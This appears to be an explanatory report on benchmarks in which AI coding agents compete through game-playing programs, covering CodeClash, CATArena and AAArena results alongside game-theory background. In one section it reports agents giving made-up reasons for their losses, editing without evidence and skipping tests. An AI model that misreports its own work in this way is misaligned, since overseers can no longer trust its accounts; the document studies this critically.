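# Strategic interaction between AI coding agents that compete through the programs they write

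## What changes when a program is judged against rivals

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read, write and run code on its own. Researchers usually evaluate such agents on tasks with a fixed test. In HumanEval, an early benchmark, the model writes a function from a short description and passes if the function returns the right values. In SWE-bench, a harder successor, the model receives a real bug report from a public software project and must change the code to pass the project's tests. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) contrasts both with a newer kind of evaluation in which coding agents write programs that compete with one another.

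When a program competes against rivals, how good it is depends on the programs it faces. It can win a contest on Monday and lose on Friday with its code unchanged, because a rival programmer has found a weakness in it. A bug fix that passes its tests will still pass them later, whatever other programmers do in the meantime.

Judging programs against rivals appeals to people who build benchmarks for a practical reason. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeClash*, a tournament benchmark for coding agents, that a unit test (a small automatic check on one piece of code) gives only a pass or a fail, and offers no guidance for further improvement once the code passes. Rivals that keep improving continue to provide a target. But the score is relative, so a weak program can come first if its rivals are also weak.

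In a contest, an author has to consider what the other authors have written, and sometimes what they will write next. Open-ended tasks don't always require this. In some benchmarks, for example, a model has to make a program run faster, which also has no obvious end point, but each model works alone and no other program reacts to what it has done.

### Two levels of play

In these contests, the coding agent and the program it writes make decisions at different times. Between matches, the agent reads the rules and the results, edits its code and submits a program. The program then plays the match without further help from the agent. The arena is the environment that runs the submitted programs against each other and scores them, and a round is one cycle of editing, playing and receiving results.

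The clearest formal statement comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, which introduces AAArena, a benchmark built on a student programming competition at Tsinghua University. At step t of a match, a program P chooses its action from a probability distribution that depends on h, the history of what the rules have let it observe so far:

a(t) ~ π_P( · | h(t) )

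The coding agent does not appear in this expression. Between matches, it replaces P with another program and updates a store of supporting material, such as tests, notes and scripts for analysing old games. The language model's weights stay fixed, so whatever the agent learns from one match to the next has to be kept in its files or in whatever record of the work it keeps.

Adaptation can happen during a match or between matches. In a tank battle, for example, the program controls where the tank drives and when it fires. It can count a rival's moves and adjust to them without any change to its code, but only in ways the coding agent thought to include. After the match, the agent can read the log, see that its tank spent most of the match stuck in a corner, and rewrite the steering rule.

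In other benchmarks, such as GameBench and TextArena, the language model chooses every move itself. It can notice something unexpected partway through a game and change its strategy, whereas a program can adapt only if its author foresaw the situation. But running a program takes little compute, so an arena can play the same pairing hundreds of times in one round and average out luck. The results also reflect both how well an agent understands the game and how well it carries out its strategy, which are more closely linked in direct play. An agent may understand the game perfectly well and still lose because its program has a bug.

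People have written programs for such contests for over forty years. The rules of Core War, in which short programs fight inside a simulated computer's memory, date from 1984. Later contests include Robocode (with programmed tanks), MIT's Battlecode, and the Tsinghua competition, whose organisers publish a new game every year. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held related tournaments, to which researchers submitted strategies for a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. A software library named after Axelrod now collects such strategies, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used 239 of them to test how well language models understand strategic code. Recently, language models have begun writing the programs, as they do for Core War in *Digital Red Queen* (2026).

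### Two small games

Game theory has terms for situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. A strategy is a rule for what to do in every situation that may come up, which also fairly describes a submitted program. A payoff is the number a player tries to maximise, such as wins, points or profit. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the other players.

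Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which these ideas matter. Two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails at the same time. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ. The table gives Even's payoff, then Odd's.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

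The payoffs in every cell add up to zero. This is a zero-sum game: one side's gain is the other side's loss.

Suppose Odd has a slight habit and shows heads 60% of the time. Even's best response is to show heads always, which wins 60% of matches and loses 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 pennies a match. More generally, if Even shows heads with probability p and Odd with probability q, Even's expected payoff is

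(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and Odd's is the same number with the sign reversed. When q is exactly one half, the second bracket is zero and nothing Even does makes any difference. When q is anything else, Even has a reply that earns money on average. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so each player can rule out an average loss only by choosing at random with equal odds.

A strategy that chooses at random with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy. The pair in which both players mix half and half is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, stated the condition in one line. Write s for the full set of strategies and u_i for player i's expected payoff; s is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy r that i could use,

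u_i(s) ≥ u_i(s with i's strategy replaced by r)

In matching pennies, any regularity in a program's play becomes a weakness once the opponent can see it. A program that alternates heads and tails does well enough until a rival's author reads the log, and then it can lose every match. Even a program that draws at random is predictable if it starts its random-number generator from the same seed each time, because it then repeats the same sequence.

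The safe program also gives up winnings against weak rivals. Against a crude program that always shows heads, the half-and-half program averages zero, while Even's best response would win a penny every match. An author who knows nothing about the rival has good reason to play the equilibrium, but one with a log full of heads has good reason to abandon it. Doing so makes the author's own program predictable.

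The prisoner's dilemma differs in that both sides can lose out together. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the traditional payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, and the same reasoning applies to Column. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the general form requires only that T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker"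 payoff for cooperating alone (0). Under that ordering, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Two coding agents can easily reach an equilibrium that leaves both worse off. Suppose both have submitted programs that always cooperate. One agent tries a version that defects and keeps it because its payoff rises from 3 to 5. The other agent's payoff falls to 0, so it switches to defection too and gets 1. Each edit raised the score of the agent that made it, but both agents now earn a third of what they earned at the start. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists this among the conceptual limits of equilibrium. An equilibrium guarantees that each player has a best response to the others, but not that any player does as well as it could.

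When the game repeats, a program can respond to what its rival did earlier, so defection may bring retaliation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the pair did not defect throughout. Nash commented that this left open what would be rational in a single play. Definitions of the repeated game usually add the condition 2R > T + S. With the payoffs above, the condition becomes 6 > 5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a match, while two steady cooperators get 3.

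Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided players may mix strategies. In principle, this applies to programming contests. An arena that caps program length allows only finitely many programs, so some equilibrium exists, perhaps a random mixture of several programs. Finding it is harder. The textbook way to check a candidate is to look for a better reply for each player in turn while holding everyone else's strategy fixed. This is quick in matching pennies, but nobody can list every program that might be a better reply to a given tank controller, so a search that finds no improvement does not prove that the candidate is an equilibrium.

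### Fixed, revising and readable rivals

Experiments with competing programs differ most in what the rivals are able to do, and three situations matter here.

In some contests, the rivals stay fixed. AAArena pits a coding agent against 1,920 archived programs that people wrote for twelve past competition games, and neither the programs nor their ratings change while the agent works. This is close to an ordinary test, though a large and demanding one. The agent still has to work out how its opponents behave, but any weakness it finds stays open, and if an edit turns out badly, it can return to an earlier version that is exactly as strong as before. The drawback is that a program can rise in the ratings by exploiting habits that an author still revising the opponent would have corrected after one defeat.

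Rivals may also revise their code. In the standard CodeClash tournament, both coding agents edit their programs between rounds and receive the logs, so when one agent's trick succeeds, the other has evidence of it.

Finally, the rivals' code may be readable, which can be combined with either of the other conditions. *RevengeBench* (2026) includes an experiment that combines it with a fixed rival. A coding agent has five rounds, of 30 simulated games each, to beat a target program that never changes. In one version the agent gets only the rules of the game; in another it also gets a reconstruction of the target's code inferred from the target's behaviour; in a third it gets the real source. The rival and the number of rounds are the same in all three, so comparing the results indicates how much knowing the code helps. Because a fixed target with readable code makes it tempting to use tricks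 that would fail if that code changed slightly, the researchers worded the prompt to discourage them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let rival agents read each other's code and revise their own programs between rounds. Before writing a new program, each agent can inspect the one its opponent submitted in the previous round. The programs also receive each other's current source code as input and can use it to decide what to do. Game theorists call a contest in which programs can read each other's code an open-source game.

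The learning problem changes when both sides revise their programs. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that a learner alone in a stable environment can settle on one fixed optimal strategy, but when others are learning too, its best response shifts each time they change.

The chase is easy to see in matching pennies if each agent submits a program that shows the same face throughout a round and, after every round, rewrites it to beat the program its opponent just used.

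| Round | Even's program | Odd's program | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | Even |
| 2 | heads | tails | Odd |
| 3 | tails | tails | Even |
| 4 | tails | heads | Odd |
| 5 | heads | heads | Even |

By round 5 both agents are back where they began, with two wins each from the first four rounds. Neither made an error of logic, since every program in the table from round 2 on is a best response to the opponent's previous program. But in half the cases, the opponent had replaced that program by the time the reply was ready. If Odd's program had stayed on heads, Even would have won every round without changing its code.

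Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the ways a learner can cope with other agents changing into five groups, in rising order of sophistication. The learner can ignore the changes. It can forget old evidence and rely on recent evidence, as both agents in the table do to an extreme. It can prepare for particular types of opponent, or build a model of the opponent from what it observes. Or it can assume that the opponent is modelling it in return. For example, if Odd foresees after round 2 that Even will switch to tails, Odd can replace its tails program with one that shows heads and win round 3. But Even could foresee that too and show heads, and this reasoning could continue without end. An agent can keep its opponent from predicting its choice only by playing the half-and-half mixture.

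Learning algorithms sometimes converge on such a mixture. Albrecht and colleagues plot two of them playing rock-paper-scissors, each adjusting its strategy in response to the other until both choose each option a third of the time. The plot shows the first 145 plays and marks the strategy they converged to at play 100,000. There are few proofs that learners will converge, and two of the results in the book cover only games with two players and two actions each. A coding agent in a CodeClash tournament has fifteen rounds. The comparison is loose, since each round can contain hundreds of games and the agent can reason about a log, while a simple algorithm only nudges its probabilities. Still, fifteen revisions leave little room for finding a good strategy by trial and error against a rival that is revising too.

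## Tournaments in which every coding agent keeps revising its program

In a CodeClash tournament, two coding agents start with identical copies of a working but weak program and spend fifteen rounds trying to beat each other. Yang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, ran 1,680 of these tournaments. The results rank the agents fairly clearly, but it is harder to tell from them whether the agents adapt to one another.

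### A CodeClash round, step by step

Each agent keeps a codebase, a folder that holds its program and any other files it writes. At the start, the folder also contains the arena's documentation and the software for running practice games. The prompt describes the game in a few sentences, and the agent has to find out the rest.

Each round begins with an edit phase, which gives the agent up to 30 turns. On each turn, the language model writes down what it is trying to do, issues one terminal command and sees the output. It can use its turns to read logs, rewrite its program, write tests or play a new version against an old one.

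Next, in the match phase, the arena checks that both programs run. If only one does, its agent wins the round. If both do, the arena usually plays them against each other 1,000 times, shuffling their starting positions. The program that wins more games wins the round (in poker, the one with more money). The arena then copies the results and game logs into both codebases, and the next edit phase begins.

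The language model keeps no memory of earlier rounds. Suppose it works out in round 3 that the rival's snake always turns left at a wall. It can use this in round 4 only if it left a note in the codebase or built the insight into its program. In the standard tournament it can't see the rival's code, so it has to infer the rival's strategy from the logs, which can run to gigabytes.

Playing 1,000 games per round removes most of the luck but magnifies small differences in strength, because a round has no minimum winning margin. A score of 501 to 499 counts as much as 1,000 to 0. A program that wins 52% of single games will win about 89% of rounds, by the binomial formula. Two programs of nearly equal strength can therefore produce a tournament score of thirteen rounds to two, even if neither agent changes its program.

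The main experiment used eight language models from 2025, which form 28 pairs. Each pair played ten tournaments of fifteen rounds in each of six arenas, for a total of 25,200 rounds. The arenas are Core War; RoboCode, a tank game; BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for space on a grid; Halite, in which players gather resources and territory; RobotRumble, in which two teams of robots fight; and Poker, which uses no-limit Texas Hold'em. The agent that wins more rounds wins the tournament. If the agents are tied, the winner of the last round that was not a draw wins the tournament.

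### Reading the ratings

Yang and colleagues summarise the tournaments with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each player gets a single number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the chance that one player beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Chess organisations usually update ratings after each event, so the order of the games affects the ratings. Yang and colleagues instead choose the ratings that make the full set of observed results most probable. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so they fix the average at 1200.

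| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker | BattleSnake | RobotRumble | Halite | RoboCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 | 1470 | 1423 | 1408 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 | 1339 | 1293 | 1522 | 1409 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 | 1357 | 1309 | 1576 | 1338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 | 1253 | 1361 | 1111 | 1033 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 | 1369 | 1092 | 1185 | 1217 |
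| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 | 1115 | 1044 | 1186 | 1315 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 | 833 | 1016 | 824 | 1033 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 | 860 | 1057 | 784 | 890 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is at the top of the overall ranking with 1389 points, and Qwen3 Coder is at the bottom with 952. The 437-point gap implies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has about a 92.5% chance of beating Qwen3 Coder in a whole tournament, since 1/(1 + 10^(−437/400)) ≈ 0.925. The ratings don't directly measure the chance of winning a single round or game.

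The top models have similar ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 29 points, which gives it a 54% chance of winning, and each rating is uncertain by 17 or 18 points. Yang and colleagues checked the order by drawing new samples from their tournaments and refitting the ratings. Any given pair of models kept its order about 98% of the time, and the same model came first in 84% to 90% of the samples, depending on the method.

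Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating in three arenas, GPT-5 in two and o3 in one. The predicted outcome between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 varies widely by arena. The ratings give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 93% chance of winning in Core War, but give GPT-5 an 88% chance in Poker. Under the overall ratings, the two are almost even, with the favorite having a 54% chance.

Elo ratings also cannot represent a cycle in which each program usually beats the next, however many games are played. Suppose program A beats B in 80 of 100 games, B beats C in 80 of 100, and C beats A in 80 of 100. Each program then wins 100 of its 200 games. The best-fitting ratings make each program's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and equal ratings do this because they predict 50 wins against each opponent. All three programs therefore get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even contest in every pairing,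 although one program in each wins 80% of the games.

The ratings make the three programs look interchangeable, but an author who knows that the next opponent is B should submit A. Ratings cannot show such cycles, which do occur among evolved programs.

### Newer results from the same arenas

Much stronger models have appeared since these eight, but CodeClash's public leaderboard still listed the same eight in March 2026. Yang and colleagues at AAArena (a different team) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, but in other games and against opponents whose programs stayed fixed. *RevengeBench* used four of the CodeClash arenas with some slightly newer models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, but its opponents were also fixed.

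*Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (September 2026) reports the latest tournaments in which both agents revise their code. These also involve models from 2025. Ivy Ning Zhang tested whether a weak agent could learn to compete from a strong one. Zhang took transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing BattleSnake and had the same model rewrite its reasoning at each step under three headings: what it had observed, what it concluded and what it was about to do. Zhang then trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model with public weights, on up to 430 of these transcripts.

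The trained model won all 12 valid rounds against Qwen3 Coder Plus, which had come last in the original ranking, and lost all 15 against Claude 4.5. Each result comes from a single tournament, so the rounds are not independent trials. Zhang excluded every round in which all 1,000 games ended the same way, reasoning that a broken program usually explains such a score.

When Zhang trained the small model on unedited transcripts from Qwen3 Coder Plus, it won only one of five valid rounds against its untrained self. A common failure was deleting a block of the starting code that the program needed to run. At the bottom of the ranking, then, part of the gap between agents comes from whether they can keep a program working through fifteen rounds of edits, which has little to do with strategy.

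### What the agents do between rounds

To find out how agents decide what to change, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review records of the agents' edit phases. GPT-5 judged whether anything the agent had seen could justify its edits, whether the agent had invented reasons for a loss, and whether it had tested its changes. Three of the authors answered the same questions for 100 records, and their majority answer matched GPT-5's in 91%, 88% and 94% of cases respectively.

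An edit counted as justified if the output of the agent's commands contained evidence of a problem that the edit addressed, such as a snake that kept running out of food. This test was fairly generous, since the agent did not have to explain the edit. A low win rate alone did not count as evidence, because it doesn't show what went wrong. Most edits by the two Claude Sonnet models were justified. Every other model made unjustified edits in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. Many agents read the first lines of a log, or calculated their win rate in the last round, and then rewrote the program.

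Agents also made up explanations. In more than 17% of rounds overall, and 46% of BattleSnake rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a reason for a loss that nothing in its record supported. Typically, an agent opened one log, read the beginning of one game and explained why it had lost, although the deciding moment came much later. An agent that never discusses its losses can't be counted as inventing reasons for them, so agents that try to diagnose what happened can score worse on this measure. When GPT-5 disagreed with the human readers on this question, it had slightly more often flagged something they had not. This suggests that the true rates may be a little lower, not that the figures are conservative, as Yang and colleagues conclude.

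The agents tested their changes inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran practice games or unit tests to check its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one round in five. The prompt had suggested both kinds of test, and the software for practice games was in the folder. Difficulty using the terminal cannot explain much of the missing testing, since more than 85% of the agents' commands ran successfully and the command after a failed one usually worked.

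The codebases grew messier as the tournaments went on. The agents kept adding files at a nearly constant rate, whereas human programmers tend to create most of their files early and then refine them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it created them. It ended one BattleSnake tournament with 52 files. Of these, 13 had names beginning with "analyze_" and mostly did the same job on different logs. The codebase is also the agent's only memory, so an agent opening this folder in round 15 first has to work out which of the 13 scripts to trust.

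All of this looks like poor practice, but it is less clear how much it hurts agents' tournament results. o3 seldom based its edits on evidence or tested them, yet it finished third, 120 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which justified most of its edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the most clutter and came first. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between win rates and how many files an agent edited, how much code it changed or how many turns it used. A plausible explanation is that the quality of the first few versions decides many tournaments, because agents wrote most of their game logic early and made smaller changes later.

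The programs did change a lot. Yang and colleagues compared the programs a model wrote in ten separate BattleSnake tournaments against the same opponent. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's programs averaged 0.41 after the first round and 0.16 after the fifteenth. Yang and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign of creativity and partly of adaptation to the opponent. But aimless editing would also make the programs less similar, so the drop alone isn't evidence of either.

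### Winning again after a loss

Yang and colleagues also measured how often agents win after losing a round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those right after a loss. For o3, the rate fell from 65% to 26%. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won less than 15% of the time and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reconsider a failed strategy or adapt to their opponents.

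That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers alone. The following calculation is this report's own and uses made-up win rates. Suppose an agent never adapts. It has the better program in two thirds of its matchups and wins 95% of the rounds in them. In the remaining third, it has the worse program and wins 25%. Within each matchup, its chance of winning a round stays the same whether it won or lost the previous one.

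- Share of rounds won: 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.717
- Share of rounds lost: 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.283
- Share of rounds lost and followed by a win: 2/3 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.094
- Win rate after a loss: 0.094 / 0.283 = 0.33

The agent wins 72% of its rounds overall but only 33% of those after a loss, close to the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Losing does not affect how it plays. Its win rate is lower after a loss because 88% of its losses come from the hardest third of its matchups. A loss is therefore a strong sign that the agent is in one of these matchups, where it will probably lose the next round too.

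This version overstates the win rate after long losing runs, where it settles at 25%. A slightly more varied mixture fixes that. If the agent wins 95% of rounds in 67% of its matchups, 30% in another 23% and 5% in the last 10%, it wins 71% of rounds overall, 29% after one loss and 13% after five in a row. All three figures match those Yang and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the agent in this model still doesn't respond to anything.

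Their data suggest that matchups do differ this much. In most arenas, one agent tended to win nearly all the rounds of a tournament. If every round had been equally open, the scores would have clustered around the average. Playing 1,000 games in each round contributes to these lopsided results, since even a small edge decides most rounds in favour of the same program.

None of this shows that the agents adapted. Their neglect of the logs is better evidence about whether they did, because it concerns their behavior and doesn't depend on the score. The rate after a loss is also a weak measure because a losing agent may improve its program a great deal and still lose if the winner has improved as well. Two-player contests are zero-sum, so the average win rate stays at one half however good the programs become.

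A cleaner test would keep the losing agent's old program and play both the old and new versions against the rival's next submission. The difference in results would show how much the revision helped or hurt. Yang and colleagues did use fixed opponents in a separate test, a ladder of human-written programs, and no model reached the top.

### Six programs at once

An agent with one rival can tailor its program to that rival, but with five rivals in the same match, a change that helps against one may hurt against another. Yang and colleagues ran 20 15-round tournaments of Core War in which programs by six of the eight models competed in the same memory.

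Elo handles only pairs of players, so this ranking uses TrueSkill, a related system that rates several players by the order in which they finish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first again, followed by o3, Grok Code Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Coder. The only change from the two-player Core War ranking was that Grok Code Fast and GPT-5 swapped places. They had been only 29 points apart in that ranking, with an uncertainty of 43 points on each rating, so chance could explain the swap.

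In the six-player contests, the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in two-player Core War. Some of this increase is due simply to having more players. If chance alone decided every round, the winner would change half the time with two players and about 83% of the time with six. Relative to those baselines, the winner still changed more often with six players, but the difference is smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

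The same caution applies to the winner's share of the points, which fell from 78.0% with two players to 28.6% with six. An equal split would give each player 50% in a two-player game and about 17% in a six-player game. The six-player winners therefore took about 1.7 times an equal share, slightly more than the 1.6 times that the two-player winners took. Yang and colleagues did not examine whether the agents ganged up on the leader or changed how much risk they took, but they mention both as subjects for later work.

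### CATArena: agents that read their rivals' code

CodeClash normally hides the rivals' code. When Yang and colleagues let three of the models see it, the order of the three did not change. In the *CATArena* tournaments (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), every agent receives the leaderboard, all the match logs and the other agents' programs after each round, so it can study the winner's code and copy from it.

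The agents compete in four games: Gomoku (five in a row on a 15-by-15 board), Texas Hold'em, bridge and chess. In two further tasks, they have no opponent and try to make software run faster, although they can still read each other's solutions. A standard run has four rounds. Each agent writes a program in the first round from the rules and a minimal example, then revises it in each of the other three after studying the feedback.

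Fu and colleagues measure separately how well an agent writes a first draft and how well it improves that draft. The first measure is the average score of the agent's round 1 program against the other round 1 programs. For the second, they play every version of every agent's program against all the others. With six agents and four rounds, that makes 24 programs. Each program's average score against the other 23 is its global score, G. Because the pool is the same for every version, a rise in G means that the later program does better against the same opponents, which round-by-round results in CodeClash can't show.

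The improvement score is the slope of a straight line fitted to an agent's G over the rounds. With four rounds, the formula reduces to

slope = 0.3 × (G4 − G1) + 0.1 × (G3 − G2)

The table shows six models, each using the same simple set of tools. The first number is the first-draft score, and the second is the slope of the fitted line. A slope of +0.1 means that the line rises by 0.3 between the first round and the last. The calculation includes programs that fail to run, which lowers the line.

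| Model | Chess | Gomoku | Bridge | Hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90, −0.061 | 0.88, +0.030 | 0.79, +0.062 | 0.58, +0.072 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.00, 0.000 | 0.23, +0.014 | 0.00, 0.000 | 0.01, +0.006 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.58, −0.214 | 0.33, −0.046 | 0.20, +0.013 | 0.04, −0.011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58, −0.158 | 0.25, +0.156 | 0.90, −0.083 | 0.01, +0.024 |
| GPT-5 | 0.38, −0.044 | 0.48, +0.012 | 0.47, −0.095 | 0.16, +0.025 |
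| Qwen3 Coder | 0.58, −0.187 | 0.85, −0.196 | 0.65, +0.003 | 0.20, +0.019 |

(All six play Hold'em at one table, so an average score there is one sixth.)

A good first program did not reliably lead to good revisions. In Gomoku, Gemini 2.5 Pro started near the bottom and improved faster than any other model, while Qwen3 Coder started near the top and got much worse. Revision did not help in chess, where five of the six models declined and the sixth, DeepSeek 3.1, had started with a program that failed on every move. Fu and colleagues suggest that when a program is very far from good play, agents can't learn anything useful from the feedback.

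They conclude that the ability to improve is a separate skill from writing a first draft. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because both measures depend on the round 1 program's score. An agent that happens to write an unusually good first draft gets a high first score and a lower slope, because its later scores have more room to drop. An unusually bad draft has the opposite effect. In a second group of commercial coding products and the best of the simple agents, the simple agent scored 0.00 with its first Gomoku program and then had the steepest rise, +0.176. The commercial products, such as Claude Code and Codex, often wrote better first drafts than the simple agent but did not improve consistently faster.

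Each result in the table comes from a single run of four rounds, so chance matters. Fu and colleagues repeated the first two rounds four times to test the rankings' stability, and report that most agents moved by less than one place. The chess results in round 2 fit this description well, with a standard deviation of about half a place in each simple agent's rank. In Gomoku, the standard deviation averaged about 1.3 places in both rounds, close to the roughly 1.5 expected if the six agents were ranked at random. Chance may therefore explain a good deal of the striking Gomoku trajectories.

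Fu and colleagues also argue against Elo ratings because, in a 100-game Hold'em tournament, the ratings fluctuated with the order of the matches, while average win rates settled. The objection applies to ratings that change after every game, not to the CodeClash ratings, which use all the results at once. Like Elo ratings, average win rates don't reveal cycles. In the example with A, B and C, each program wins half its games on average.

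The average also depends on which programs are in the pool. Suppose an exact copy of B joins those three programs. A now has two opponents that it beats 80% of the time, so its average rises to 60%. B stays at 50% and C drops to 40%, although nobody has written a better program. This can easily happen in CATArena because agents copy each other's strategies, which raises the average of any program that beats the most copied one. Fu and colleagues compared what programs did in the same Hold'em situations and found that DeepSeek 3.1 and Doubao had abandoned their own logic in round 2 to imitate others.

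Copying may also have made the agents' scores more similar, since the spread between them shrank over the rounds in Hold'em and bridge. Average scores rose over the rounds in Gomoku, Hold'em and bridge and fell in chess, but each of these trends is based on four data points.

One log shows an agent using its rivals' code well. Before writing its third Hold'em program, Claude Code found the tournament report and extracted each agent's win count. It had 10 wins, while the two best rivals had 35 and 30. It then read the code of those two rivals and of its own earlier programs.

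Fu and colleagues tested how much reading the other agents' code helped by having each of the six simple agents rewrite its second program with access to its own logs but not to the others' code. The table gives the global scores in Gomoku.

| Model | First program | Second, own logs only | Second, with rivals' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.814 | 0.520 | 0.951 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.363 | 0.265 | 0.333 |
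| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.716 | 0.039 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.225 | 0.794 | 0.118 |
| GPT-5 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.618 |

Most revisions made the program worse. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved when it could read its rivals' code, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when it couldn't. Fu and colleagues say that most models improve mainly by reflecting on their own results and treat the others' code as noise, but their results don't show that either source helps more. If we include one of the tasks without opponents, a test of how fast algorithms run, agents improved on their first program in four of the twelve cases with the others' code and in four without it.

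Agents could have avoided many of these losses by playing each new program against the old one and keeping whichever did better. Fu and colleagues note that agents often replaced a good strategy with a worse one. The researchers also ran Gomoku and the algorithm task for seven rounds instead of four. Most of the gains came in the first few rounds, and after that the agents' ranking changed little.

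## Improving against opponents that stay fixed

When every rival keeps revising, a drop in an agent's results may only mean that the others have improved. Opponents that never change remove the ambiguity. Suppose an opponent pool, the set of programs that a program has to play, contains N fixed programs, Q₁ to Q_N. A program P then has the average payoff

V(P) = [u(P, Q₁) + … + u(P, Q_N)] / N

where u(P, Q) is P's expected payoff against Q. While the pool stays frozen, only edits to P can change V(P).

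But freezing the pool also changes what counts as good play. Suppose Even, the player in matching pennies who wins when the coins match, faces ten fixed programs, of which seven always show heads and three always show tails. A program that always shows heads beats seven of the ten, while one that picks heads or tails with equal probability beats five on average. Mixing can't help here, since a mixture's average payoff lies between those of the programs it mixes. The predictable program scores best because no opponent in the pool reads its log, although a rival who did could beat it every time.

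### AAArena: twelve games and 1,920 human programs

The pools in AAArena range from 44 programs for a maze game called Pacman to 323 for a resource game called Dorado. For each game, the coding agent gets the rules, the leaderboard and the source code of only one program, the one ranked 40th.

Yang and colleagues limit two kinds of feedback separately. In a test match, the agent chooses up to eight opponents and receives detailed replays. It can test against 128 opponents in total, counting repeats. In a full evaluation, the program plays the whole pool, and the agent receives the program's rating, rank and result against each opponent. The agent gets 16 full evaluations, and its score is the best rating from any of them, so a bad edit uses up an evaluation but can't lower the final rank. The agent's thinking time is not limited. Over the 12 games, GPT-6 Sol used 260 million tokens (the fragments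 of text that a model reads and writes), and Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million.

The rating is an Elo rating fitted to all the results at once, with every opponent's rating held fixed. (One imaginary draw against an average opponent keeps the rating finite if the program wins every game.) As a result, it depends only on the program's total points, not on which opponents it beats. A program that loses only to the leader gets the same rating as one that beats the leader and loses only to the weakest program. A program can therefore rank first without beating the best human program, as Yang and colleagues point out.

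The table gives the median rank from three runs. The size of the rules is the number of elements in a formal description of each game. Chess has 1,551 by the same count.

| Game | Pool | Size of rules | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen 3.8 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | LongCat 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1,127 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| SnakeGo | 141 | 1,538 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
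| Rollman | 64 | 1,539 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 1,823 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| AntWar | 114 | 2,160 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| LostSpace | 111 | 2,297 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 77 |
| AquaWar | 170 | 2,531 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Generals | 197 | 2,683 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 17 | 23 | 58 |
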